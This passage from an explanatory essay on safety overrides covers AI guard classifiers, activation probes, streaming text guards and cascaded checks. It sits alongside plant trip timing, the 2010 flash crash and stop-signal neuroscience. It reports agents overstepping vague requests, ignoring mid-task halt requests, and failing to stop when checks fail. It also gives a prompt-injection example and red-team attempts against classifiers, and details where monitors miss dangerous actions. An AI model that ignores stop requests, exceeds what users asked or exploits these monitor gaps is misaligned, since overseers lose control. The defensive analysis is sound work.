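When Anthropic's engineers also gave the classifier the explanations and the results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the engineers removed the user's messages and showed the classifier only the agent's tool calls (the operations it asks the software to run), it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for these comparisons, and the set contains only 52 cases, so small differences between versions could be chance.

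The classifier can still block harmful actions when tool results are withheld from it. Suppose an agent reads a file containing a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and then tries to comply. The classifier never receives the file's contents, but it can block the action because the agent is sending passwords to an address the user never mentioned. It also receives any script the agent writes before the script runs, because writing a file is itself a tool call.

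The drawback is that the classifier can't always trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

Delegation between agents creates a subtler problem. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's record. A classifier reading that record would treat every task as fully authorised, even though the instruction came from an agent the classifier is supposed to check. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user said. It runs the classifier again when the second agent finishes, in case something that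 agent read has hijacked it. A flag at that stage only adds a warning to the results.

The classifier's decisions are less separate from the agents it checks than its inputs are. When Anthropic described the system, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as those agents. In the plant guidance's terms, this is closer to identical than to diverse separation. Two models with similar training may misread the same request in the same way.

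The misses are weak evidence of this. An agent that oversteps has often taken a vague request, such as "clean up old branches", as permission for something drastic. When the classifier misses an overstep, it has typically made the same mistake, taking a vague remark as consent. But an agent had already overstepped in all 52 cases, so they may just have been hard to judge. Running another company's model on the same cases would help show which explanation is right.

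The software that enforces a block is separate from the agent. When the classifier blocks a command, this software doesn't run it, and the agent can't override that. The software also sends the agent an instruction not to work around the block. The agent could ignore this instruction, which is why there is a limit on repeated blocks.

### Reading the model from the inside

The opposite approach is to read the guarded model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode what the model has extracted so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest kind, if **h** is the list of activations at some layer, the probe calculates

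s = **w** · **h** + b

and raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold. The weights **w** and the constant b come from training on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The guarded model has to compute **h** anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication per number and a sum. A separate classifier has to process the whole record with a model of its own.

A probe can also detect things that never appear in a command. Suppose one agent copies a file for a legitimate backup, and another copies the same file to leak it later. The commands are identical, but the agents' activations may differ.

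The probe's weakness is that its sensor sits inside the controller. Suppose an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy and starts to delete it. Anthropic lists this kind of honest mistake among the main reasons agents do damage. If the model represents the database as a test copy, its activations look like those for a routine deletion, and the probe detects nothing wrong. The tank's trip fails in the same way when it reads the same stuck float as the filling controls. A classifier that reads the user's messages might still detect that the user never mentioned a test copy.

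Retraining the guarded model changes its activations, so a probe fitted to one version may not work on the next. A classifier that reads commands doesn't have this problem, because a command to delete a table looks the same whichever model wrote it.

The two approaches fail on different cases, which is a reason to use both. Anthropic makes a similar argument about monitoring a model's written reasoning. Rules about actions can still catch a model that hides its intentions, and monitoring its reasoning may reveal bad intentions when its actions look harmless.

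### Asking an agent to stop

Some designs send the agent a message to stop and rely on it to comply. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often this works. He gave agents simple jobs on a server, such as checking disk space and memory. The server displayed either a notice at login that automated access was forbidden or a message partway through the job to halt.

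Munirathinam also tested an enforced stop. An agent works in a loop in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. He added a program that checked each result for the halt marker and ended the loop as soon as the marker appeared, so the model could not propose another command.

| How the stop reached the agent | Models | Agents that stopped |
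|---|---|---|
| Notice at login, before any work | Four models from three companies | 66 of 80 |
| Request in a command's output, midway | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Same request as a message in the conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 |
| Request in a command's output, midway | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 |
| Request during a simulated task | Six models | 28 of 120 |
| Enforced stop during the same simulated task | The same six models | 120 of 120 |

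The two OpenAI models failed in different ways depending on where the halt request appeared. None of the agents mentioned it when it came in a command's output. All 20 acknowledged it when it came as a message in the conversation, where it was more visible, but they still finished the remaining checks and mentioned the halt in their final report.

The average for the six models also hides a large difference between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100. An operator who had tested only Gemini would have concluded that asking a model to stop was enough.

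Munirathinam acknowledges several limits. The enforced stop works by construction, so stopping the agent 120 out of 120 times shows only that the program had no faults in live use. The test used simulated tools, and the stop would not affect an agent that can act outside the loop. The jobs were short and harmless, and an agent that runs two more read-only checks before reporting back is not clearly defying anyone. Most of the models are now old, so the compliance rates may not describe current ones.

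The experiment also did not test whether the override could recognise a danger, which is the hardest part of its job. The experimenter inserted the halt marker as a fixed piece of text, so the perfect score measures only how reliably the override acted on that marker.

### Giving an agent permission to stop

An agent could also watch for trouble itself and stop without an outside signal, in which case the override would not be separate from the controller at all. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 recent models on this in *DMAIC-Bench*, using industrial quality-control problems in which an early check determines whether a later analysis makes sense. For example, an engineer has to check the gauge before studying why a part's width varies. If the gauge itself accounts for more than 30 percent of the variation, the study is worthless, and the engineer should stop or take another route.

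Many of the benchmark's 97 tasks come in matched versions that differ only in the data, so that the check passes in one and fails in the other. Without matched versions, an agent that always stopped would look cautious. At the matched decisions, the models correctly went ahead 92 percent of the time when the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19 percent of the time when it failed.

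Poor sensing explains only part of this. In 272 of the decisions where the check failed, the agent had calculated and reported the result correctly, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions to say that a justified stop would count as finishing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 percent on the 52 decisions where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82 to 67 percent on the 248 where it should have continued. It therefore made about 29 more correct decisions in the first group and about 37 fewer in the second. The other 12 models all remained below 50 percent in the first group, and DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23 percent.

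In a follow-up on 32 tasks, the prompt stated the rule itself without mentioning what counted as finishing. This raised DeepSeek's correct stops by 25 percentage points with almost no loss of correct continuations. The same wording reduced GPT-6 Astra's correct continuations by 42 points, with no clear gain in correct stops. A prompt that helps one model stop when it should can therefore make another stop when it should continue, so a company would have to test the prompt again each time it changed models.

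The scoring counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result, which makes the models look worse than their reports do. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 decisions where the check had failed, and estimated that the agents' final reports relied on invalid evidence in 47 percent of such cases, with an interval from 31 to 61 percent. The rates also depend heavily on the setting. On 16 genetics tasks with more explicit instructions, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions. Nothing in the benchmark was dangerous, since every action was a calculation on generated data.

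The benchmark also had an enforced control, a separate program that withheld some batches of data until the agent declared that the necessary checks had passed. Its logs record no unauthorised access to withheld data in any run. But the program could not control how the agent used data it had already released. When a check and the forbidden analysis used the same batch, the agent had everything it needed to run the analysis and could decide for itself whether to do so. Likewise, an outside override on a coding agent can block only what has to pass through it.

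### Separation for the coding agent

In the running example, the guard model detects 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions each day. If the surrounding software enforces the guard's decisions, all 8.3 are stopped. If the guard could only send the agent a request to stop, and the agent complied at the six models' average rate of 28/120, about 1.9 would be stopped.

If the company relied on permission to stop instead, and the agent changed as much as GPT-6 Astra did, the agent would stop 5.6 more of the 10 dangerous actions. But it would correctly continue with about 1,500 fewer of the 9,990 harmless ones each day, a drop of 15 percentage points, compared with the guard's 40 false stops. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because most of an agent's actions are routine and the benchmark measured decisions at difficult points. Even a hundredth of the estimated loss, however, would be 15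 actions a day.

The company should therefore put the stop in the software that runs the commands and holds the credentials. The guard should read the user's messages from a log that the agent can't edit, and the commands exactly as the software receives them. A guard from a different model family would be less likely to share the agent's misreadings, but the company would have to send its code to a second supplier and check that the new guard is as accurate as the old one.

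The guard's own settings also need protection. Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block an agent that tries to change its own permissions or turn off logging, but this protection is only as reliable as the classifier's judgement. The company can protect the settings better by keeping them on a system the agent has no write access to, and requiring a person to unlock them for each change and lock them again afterwards.

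## Stopping in time

A well-separated guard can still fail by being slow. Every override has to detect the danger, decide what to do and finish doing it within its time budget:

detection time + decision time + actuation time < time budget.

The slowest part of an override differs between systems. In the American trading halt of March 9, 2020, detection was the slowest part, and the halt came late because the index lagged behind the market. In a chemical plant, the slowest part is often the valve. In a guard model, it is usually the decision.

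### The race between going and stopping

When a person tries to cancel a movement, the timing varies from one attempt to the next, so the stop doesn't always arrive in time. In 1984, the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan used the independent race model to explain how often it does. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as a race between two runners. The go runner starts when the cue appears and finishes with the button press. The stop runner starts when the stop signal appears and finishes when the movement is cancelled. Whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses the button.

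Let T be the go time, measured from the cue to the press. Let d be the delay between the cue and the stop signal, and S the stop-signal reaction time. The stop process finishes at d + S, so the press escapes if T is shorter than that. If F(t) is the proportion of go times shorter than t, then

P(escape) = P(T < d + S) = F(d + S).

Researchers take F from ordinary trials, which have no stop signal. This works only if the stop signal leaves the go process unchanged until cancellation, which is what "independent" means here.

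Suppose a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and the stop process takes 220 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the cue, the stop process finishes at 420 milliseconds, 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time. About 21 percent of go times are shorter than that, and in those cases the person presses despite the signal.

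| Delay before the stop signal | Stop process finishes at | Presses that escape | Average time of escaped presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 420 ms | 21% | 363 ms |
| 250 ms | 470 ms | 38% | 400 ms |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 58% | 432 ms |

A signal that comes a tenth of a second later nearly triples the escapes. The calculation treats S as constant. S probably varies, but a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds would raise the escapes at the shortest delay only from 21 to 23 percent.

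An experimenter has to estimate S, the stop-signal reaction time, from the delay, the go times and the escape rate. In most experiments, a computer lengthens the delay by a fixed step, often 50 milliseconds, after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, which pushes the escape rate towards one half. Suppose a participant completes 200 go trials and presses the button on 45 percent of the stop trials. Since 45 percent of 200 is 90, the stop process must typically finish at about the 90th fastest go time. If that time is 487 milliseconds and the average delay was 267 milliseconds, S is the difference, 220 milliseconds.

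A popular shortcut subtracts the mean delay from the mean go time. The result is too high when a few very slow responses raise the mean go time. In the example, the delay would settle at about 280 milliseconds. If lapses of attention raised the mean go time to 530 milliseconds but left the median at 500, the shortcut would give 250 milliseconds instead of 220.

Verbruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 stop trials per person. They advise against estimating S for anyone who responds on fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of those trials. Even the better method overestimates S if the person sometimes fails to begin to stop.

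### Where the race model fails

The model predicts that escaped presses will be faster than ordinary ones, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. The last column of the table shows this, with all three averages well below 500 milliseconds. If a participant's escaped presses are slower than their ordinary ones, Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers not to estimate S for that person.

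*Stopping eyes and hands* (Gulberti, Arndt and Colonius, 2014) tested this prediction on six people, each of whom completed at least 16 sessions after training. When a dot jumped to one side, they had to look at it, raise the forearm on that side, or do both. On a quarter of the trials, a noise signalled them to stop. All six people made some eye movements that violated the model. Eye movements made despite an early stop signal were slower than ordinary ones and tended to be smaller, so the signal had apparently begun to affect the movement without cancelling it.

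These violations occurred mainly at short delays, when stopping rarely fails. One proposed explanation is that the stop and go processes run separately most of the time and interact strongly just before the end. In that case, the race model would still be a good approximation for most purposes, even though the brain's stop and go pathways share circuitry.

Brain recordings give some support to the idea that failed stops are late. *Biophysical modeling of frontocentral ERP generation links circuit-level mechanisms of action-stopping* (Diesburg, Wessel and Jones, 2023) used scalp recordings from 234 people doing a stop-signal task. One brain wave began earlier when people stopped successfully. The researchers simulated a patch of cortex to find what could produce this difference, and a later input explained the failed stops better than a weaker one. But two earlier waves differed in both timing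 and strength, and the result depends on the simulation being a fair model of that patch of cortex.

The experiment on eyes and hands also shows that the time available to stop a movement depends on which body part is moving. Gulberti and colleagues recorded the biceps as well as the finger. Participants kept the finger in place on 58 percent of stop trials, but the biceps stayed inactive on only 51 percent. On about 7 percent of the trials, then, the command had already reached the arm, and participants still stopped the movement before the finger lifted. Rapid eye movements can't be stopped this late, because the opposing muscles can't halt one that has begun.

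### Process safety time

Plant engineers call the time budget the process safety time, but they don't agree on when it starts. EEMUA's *Process safety time* uses the definition in the standard IEC 61508-2, in which it runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) starts it when the measurement reaches the trip limit, because engineers may not be able to tell when the original failure happened.

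The difference can be large. Suppose the vessel from the earlier example, which must stay below 100 bar and has a trip limit of 89, is at 79 bar when the cooling fails, and the pressure then climbs by 2 bar a second. The pressure takes 10.5 seconds to reach 100 bar, but the first 5 pass before it reaches the trip limit. An engineer who thought the equipment had the full 10.5 seconds might install a valve that takes 8 seconds to close. The valve would finish closing 13 seconds after the failure, 2.5 seconds too late. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the committee behind the process-industry standard is retiring the term because people have misused it so much, and is replacing it with "maximum equipment response time".

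The system has 5.5 seconds to respond after the pressure reaches the trip limit. The sensor may read 1 bar low, which could delay the trip by half a second, so the sensor, logic and valve have 5 seconds between them. Dearden's main point is that they must still meet this limit at the end of their service life, because deposits and worn seals slow equipment down. The table below applies his suggested rates of slowing to assumed response times for new equipment.

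| Part | When new | Slowing per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.5 s | 2% | 0.60 s |
| Logic | 0.2 s | 0.5% | 0.21 s |
| Valve in a clean gas | 3.0 s | 2% | 3.60 s |
| Valve in a liquid that leaves deposits | 3.0 s | 10% | 6.00 s |

When new, the system takes 3.7 seconds with either valve. After ten years, it takes 4.41 seconds with the clean valve, which still meets the 5-second limit, but 6.81 seconds with the fouled one. With the fouled valve, the system exceeds the limit after a little over four years, so the plant would have to overhaul the valve by then or buy a faster one.

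A common rule of thumb is that a trip should take less than half the process safety time, which would be 2.75 seconds here. Dearden shows that this amounts to assuming that the trip slows by 10 percent a year for ten years. The rule would reject the system with the clean valve, even though that system has time to spare. He admits that his own rates are rough guesses and recommends measuring the real ones, with tests after perhaps three, six and twelve months.

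Plant engineers also plan for the slowest response. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for one make of safety controller, tells designers always to assume the maximum response time. If they planned for the average instead, a trip that took 5 seconds on average and had 5 seconds available could be late about half the time.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

A trading halt may have to take effect within seconds. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a fund manager's program was selling a very large number of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, and a crash followed. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash and released their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

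FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts in all, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy shares in a large fund that tracks the index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. In the 15 seconds before that, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, and the price fell 1.7 percent. At that rate, the price would have fallen nearly another 7 percent in one more minute, so there was no time for people to discuss a halt.

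At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. It does this when pending "stop orders", which sell automatically once the price falls far enough, could set off a further slide. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price rose about 3.8 percent to 1,097 within three minutes.

The pause probably helped the price recover, but nobody can tell how much. CME Group (2010) credited it with "ultimately leading to the market rally", though the company was defending its own safeguard. The timing supports its account, and the seller's departure can't explain the recovery, because the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. However, this was a single event, and bargain hunters might have bought at that price without a pause.

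The pause may have worked partly because it covered nearly the whole market for those futures. In testimony to the US Senate, Noll (2010) called it "effectively, a market-wide halt", because almost all S&P futures traded on that one exchange.

Individual shares traded on many exchanges, and some kept falling. CME Group records that Procter & Gamble shares reached their low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the futures pause began. The New York Stock Exchange had restricted its own trading in both shares, but orders went to other exchanges where there were few buyers. Some of the remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that nobody expected to trade at. An override that acts within seconds on one exchange gives little protection if the same orders can go to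 another.

Like a shutdown valve, the five-second trading pause had to take effect before time ran out, but it also gave people and programs more time to enter, change or cancel orders. The brain may gain time in a similar way, with a brief general pause before it cancels a specific movement.

### Checking text as a model writes it

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A guard model can check the finished reply, make the model wait after each sentence, or check one sentence while the model writes the next. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guard of the last kind and compared the delays. Suppose a reply has N tokens in M sentences, the model writes v tokens a second, and each check takes D seconds. The total times are:

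- After the reply: N/v + D
- Between sentences: N/v + M × D
- Alongside the writing: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

Here Δ is the time by which a check outlasts the writing of the next sentence:

Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v)).

The last D in the third formula is the check on the final sentence, when no more writing remains to hide the delay.

In the researchers' tests, an average reply had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, which were short because the software also splits the text at commas. A check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, writing the reply takes 3.2 seconds. Checking afterwards brings the total to about 3.24 seconds, and checking between sentences brings it to about 3.78. Checking alongside the writing also gives about 3.24, because each sentence takes 200 milliseconds to write, which is longer than a check, so Δ is zero.

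Checking afterwards and checking alongside take the same total time, but checking alongside lets the user read checked text much sooner. With a check at the end, the user either reads unchecked text for 3.2 seconds or waits 3.24 seconds for the first word. With checks alongside, the first sentence appears after about 0.24 seconds, and the software holds each later sentence until the guard has cleared it. Checks alongside add delay only when the model writes faster than about 278 tokens a second. Even at 320, Yu and colleagues put the added time at about a tenth of a second, compared with more than half a second for checks between sentences.

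These are average times from a simulation that replayed finished replies. A plant engineer would also want to know how long the slowest check took. But a slow check does less harm here than a slow valve does in a plant, because the text waits for the check to finish. A two-second check would freeze the reply, but the reader would not see an unchecked sentence.

Even a fast check needs enough text to detect harm. On the researchers' own test set, SentGuard flagged 55 percent of harmful replies by the end of the first sentence, 90 percent by the second and 96 percent by the fourth. If it flags a reply only at the fourth sentence, the user has already seen the first three. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false stop. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of harmless replies at some point.

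### Keeping up with every token

Some guards check after every token. To find out whether such a guard can keep up, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, divide the time for one check, r, by the time the model takes to write one token, g:

ρ = r / g.

Let ρ be the guard's time per check divided by the model's time per token. If ρ is below 1, the guard's decision arrives before the next token appears. If ρ is above 1, the user sees about ρ − 1 extra tokens, rounded up. The slowest guard in the study took 9.5 milliseconds per check. With a small model that wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds, ρ was 0.97, which left almost no margin. With a much larger model that took 99.2 milliseconds per token, ρ was 0.10. Speeding up a model can therefore make its existing guard too slow.

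SentGuard's 36-millisecond check would be too slow to use on every token at 50 tokens a second. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, so ρ would be 1.8, and the user would see one extra token if the guard always skipped to the newest text. If it checked every token in turn, it would keep falling further behind. After two seconds, the model would have written 100 tokens and the guard would have checked 55.

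A guard can also gain time by predicting harm. Kavumba and colleagues trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in the training data, they had each of four models write four continuations. Another guard scored all sixteen, and StreamGuard was trained to predict the average score. StreamGuard can therefore flag a sentence that is heading towards dangerous instructions before the instructions appear.

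The largest version, tested on 813 harmful replies, raised a flag by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6 percent of them, later in 2.5 percent, and never in 4.9 percent. Late flags count as misses, so the miss rate was 7.4 percent. A guard of the same size, trained to detect the point at which a reply becomes harmful, missed 10.1 percent on the same measure. The deadline was lenient, because a flag at the end of the harmful sentence counted as on time even though a user watching the reply appear token by token could have read most of that sentence.

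### Actions have to wait

Software can hold text back while a guard checks it, and even a reader who has seen half of a harmful sentence may still be missing the important part. But a command can do all its damage as soon as it runs, and like a rapid eye movement, it may be impossible to stop once it has started.

Suppose the company in the running example tried to save time by executing each command while the guard checked it. If a check takes one second, any command that finishes sooner escapes, however accurate the guard is. In the race model's terms, the delay d is zero, S is one second, and the escape rate is the proportion of commands that finish within a second. If half of the 10 dangerous commands a day are that quick, and the guard recognises quick and slow ones equally well, it would stop only about 4.2 a day instead of 8.3.

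The software should therefore wait for the check to finish before starting a command, so that the command can't run before the check can stop it. Yu and colleagues also recommend separate permission checks for an agent's use of tools, because SentGuard checks only text.

If each check took one second, 10,000 checks a day would add up to about 2 hours 47 minutes of waiting, spread over all the agent's sessions. The company can reduce this waiting. The agent can plan its next step during a check, and if the restore script can undo a change, the agent can make it before the check finishes. The guard can also start reading a command while the agent is still writing it, but it has to check the finished version too, because the last few characters may determine whether the command deletes a temporary folder or the whole project.

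Some harmful actions last long enough to interrupt. If an agent starts copying a 6-gigabyte customer database to an outside address at 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes a minute. A monitor that needs five seconds to detect the transfer and one more to cut the connection would stop it after 600 megabytes, a tenth of the data, had gone. Monitoring during the action can limit the damage when the first check fails, but it can't replace that check.

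The company also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. It could block any command whose check takes more than ten seconds, just as the pressure vessel's shutdown valve closes when it loses power. If the software ran those commands instead, an overloaded guard would let every command through.

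## A fast rough check before a slow careful one

In the running example, every command has to wait for its check, so the company wants the check to be quick. But quick checks are less accurate. The company can run a quick check on every command and a careful check only on those the quick one flags.

Suppose the quick check takes 0.3 seconds and the careful one takes 4. Running the careful check on all 10,000 daily actions would add 40,000 seconds of waiting, or about 11 hours. If the quick check runs on every action and the careful one runs only on the 858 it flags, they add 10,000 × 0.3 + 858 × 4 = 6,432 seconds, or about 1 hour 47 minutes.

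The times are assumptions, but the 858 follows from the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, which works this way. The same model does both checks. In the quick check, it must answer yes or no in a single token and is told to lean towards blocking. In the careful check, it gets the same input but is told to reason before deciding. Because only the instruction at the end changes, the system can reuse almost all the processing from the quick check.

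### What the careful check costs

In this design, the careful check can release an action that the quick check flagged, but it never sees the actions that the quick check let through. Let f be the share of harmless actions that the quick check flags, and m the share of dangerous actions that it misses. Of the flagged actions, suppose the careful check releases a share g of the harmless ones and a share r of the dangerous ones. For the two checks together,

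false-stop rate = f × (1 − g)

miss rate = m + (1 − m) × r.

Adding the careful check can therefore lower the false-stop rate but never raise it. The miss rate rises if the careful check ever releases a dangerous action, and otherwise stays the same.

Auto mode's quick check flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4 percent. The careful check therefore upheld 0.4/8.5, or about 5 percent, of the false flags and released the other 95 percent. On the 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Solving the second equation for r gives

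r = (0.17 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) ≈ 0.11.

The careful check released about 11 percent of the dangerous actions it received. In the running example, a day's actions divide as follows.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 9,990 | 10 |
| Quick check flags | 849 | 9.3 |
| Careful check releases | 809 | 1.0 |
| Careful check blocks | 40 | 8.3 |

The careful check spares the company about 809 false stops a day but lets through about one more dangerous action. Without it, about 99 percent of stops would be false.

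The 11 percent is uncertain because it comes from only five or six actions out of about 49. The true rate could plausibly be between 4 and 24 percent. The rate also depends on the kind of danger. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, the miss rate rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent, so the careful check released only about 4 percent of the attempts it received. An agent that oversteps is usually doing something close to what the user asked for, so the careful check is more likely to wrongly treat the action as permitted. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording that helped more than it hurt.

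If the company ran the careful check on every action, it would still miss most of the 17 percent of dangerous actions that get past the two checks now. The careful check would release the same 10.4 percent it releases now and miss some of the 6.6 percent that currently never reach it, so its miss rate would be between 10.4 and 17 percent. Its false-stop rate would be at least 0.4 percent, because it would have more harmless actions to misjudge. Running the fast check first therefore saves a great deal of time without adding false stops, but it may miss a few more dangerous actions.

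### Making the quick check cheaper

The same design can save computing as well as time. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used it to guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started with one classifier that read each reply together with the user's prompt, which worked better than the previous generation of classifiers but needed 50 percent more computing.

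They then put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost, and set it to pass roughly 10 percent of exchanges to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The small classifier accounts for about 77 percent of this compute because it has to read everything, so any large further reduction had to come from the quick check. In the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations, which takes almost no compute. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges for further checking, so the average compute was about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier pair's 0.43. Their measurements also showed an eightfold reduction from the earlier pair, and about a fortyfold reduction from the single classifier they had started with. Newer models and better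 software contributed to the fortyfold reduction.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The first version, from 2025, added 23.7 percent.

If a quick check refused requests by itself, it would have to be accurate, because each false alarm would turn away a user. It can be much less selective when it only sends requests to a slower, more careful check. The probe, for example, flags about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally blocks.

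The final system also combines its two checks differently from auto mode, where the careful check's decision replaces the quick one's. Here the final score is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the exchange stays blocked, even though the classifier alone would have released it. Averaging helps most when the two checks make different mistakes. On a set of past attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's scores than the other classifier's did, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

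In a month-long shadow deployment from December 2025, the final system scored live traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, which Cunningham and colleagues compare with 0.38 percent for the version published in 2025. However, their rebuilt version of that older design flagged only 0.073 percent, and the pair of classifiers without the probe flagged 0.036 percent. The probe greatly reduced the computation the system needed, but it probably didn't reduce false stops.

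Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system, in about 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as useful if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an unguarded model's answer. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

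Finding only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to beat. Testers had found five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier pair of classifiers, which didn't have the probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding one could easily be luck. Experts outside the paid testing programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found attacks on the earlier pair that worked across the whole subject. The programme had found no such attack.

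### Price bands and a 15-second wait

The second check can be a timer instead of a better classifier, as in limit up-limit down, the American rule for single stocks. That rule replaced an earlier circuit breaker that a mistaken trade could trigger.

Under the current rule, the market's data system sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5 percent either way for large, heavily traded stocks and 10 percent for most others, and wider for very cheap shares. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band.

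Suppose a stock has averaged $50 and somebody accidentally enters a huge order to sell at any price. The order fills all the bids down to $47.50, the bottom of the band. The unsold shares remain on offer at $47.50, and the stock enters a "limit state". Anyone can still buy at that price. If buyers take all the shares on offer or the seller cancels the rest within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.

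The band works immediately and doesn't distinguish an error from real news. This does little harm, because it only prevents people from trading at more extreme prices for a few seconds. A pause is more disruptive, so the rule requires 15 seconds of evidence first. A typing error in a busy stock will often clear in that time as bargain hunters buy the cheap shares. If the company has just announced a disaster, buyers won't want the shares at $47.50, and the pause gives them time to work out a new price.

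The rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture during the flash crash, because one cent is far below any such band. It also closes the gap that let orders move to other exchanges that day.

The price band can still miss a slower fall because it follows the price down. In a steady decline, a five-minute average lags the current price by about two and a half minutes, so the price reaches the edge of a 5 percent band only if it falls by at least roughly 2 percent a minute. A stock that lost 1.5 percent a minute for 20 minutes would lose about a quarter of its value without a pause. The market-wide breaker catches slow declines in the index because it measures them from the previous day's close.

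### Does the brain pause first and cancel later?

The pedestrian who steps back from a speeding car might also have frozen for an instant at a harmless horn. Schmidt and Berke proposed the pause-then-cancel model in 2017 to explain this, based on experiments with rats. Diesburg and Wessel adapted it to humans in 2021.

In this model, any striking event triggers the hyperdirect pathway, which quickly and briefly suppresses movement throughout the body. A slower process then responds to what the event requires. If a movement has to stop, this process cancels that particular movement, probably through the indirect pathway. Otherwise, the pause ends and the movement goes ahead a little late.

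The model predicts that even signals people should ignore will slow them down. Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 Parkinson's patients in *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*. The patients' implanted stimulators could also record from the subthalamic nucleus, which let them do a complicated task outside the operating theatre. Most were on their usual medication during the task.

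Two white circles were the signal for the patients to press a button with each index finger. On some trials, the circles then changed colour. If both turned gold, the patients had to stop both hands. If one turned gold, they had to stop only the hand on that side. If both turned blue, they had to ignore the change and press as usual.

The researchers counted short bursts of rhythmic activity in the subthalamic nucleus. These bursts accompany the suppression of movement. They became rarer as the patients prepared to press. After any of the three colour changes, the bursts quickly returned to their resting rate, and activity in the hand muscles dipped. This happened even when the circles turned blue and the patients didn't have to stop.

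The results differed only later. When both hands had to stop, bursts became more frequent than at rest and remained so for more than a second. When at least one hand had to continue, they became rarer again until the patient had pressed. Scalp recordings didn't differ between the three signals until about 450 milliseconds after the colour change, although the patients' average stop-signal reaction time was only 330 milliseconds.

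The unnecessary pause slowed the patients down. They took 673 milliseconds on average to press when the circles stayed white, and 809 when the circles turned blue. When they had to stop one hand, the other took 955 milliseconds to press.

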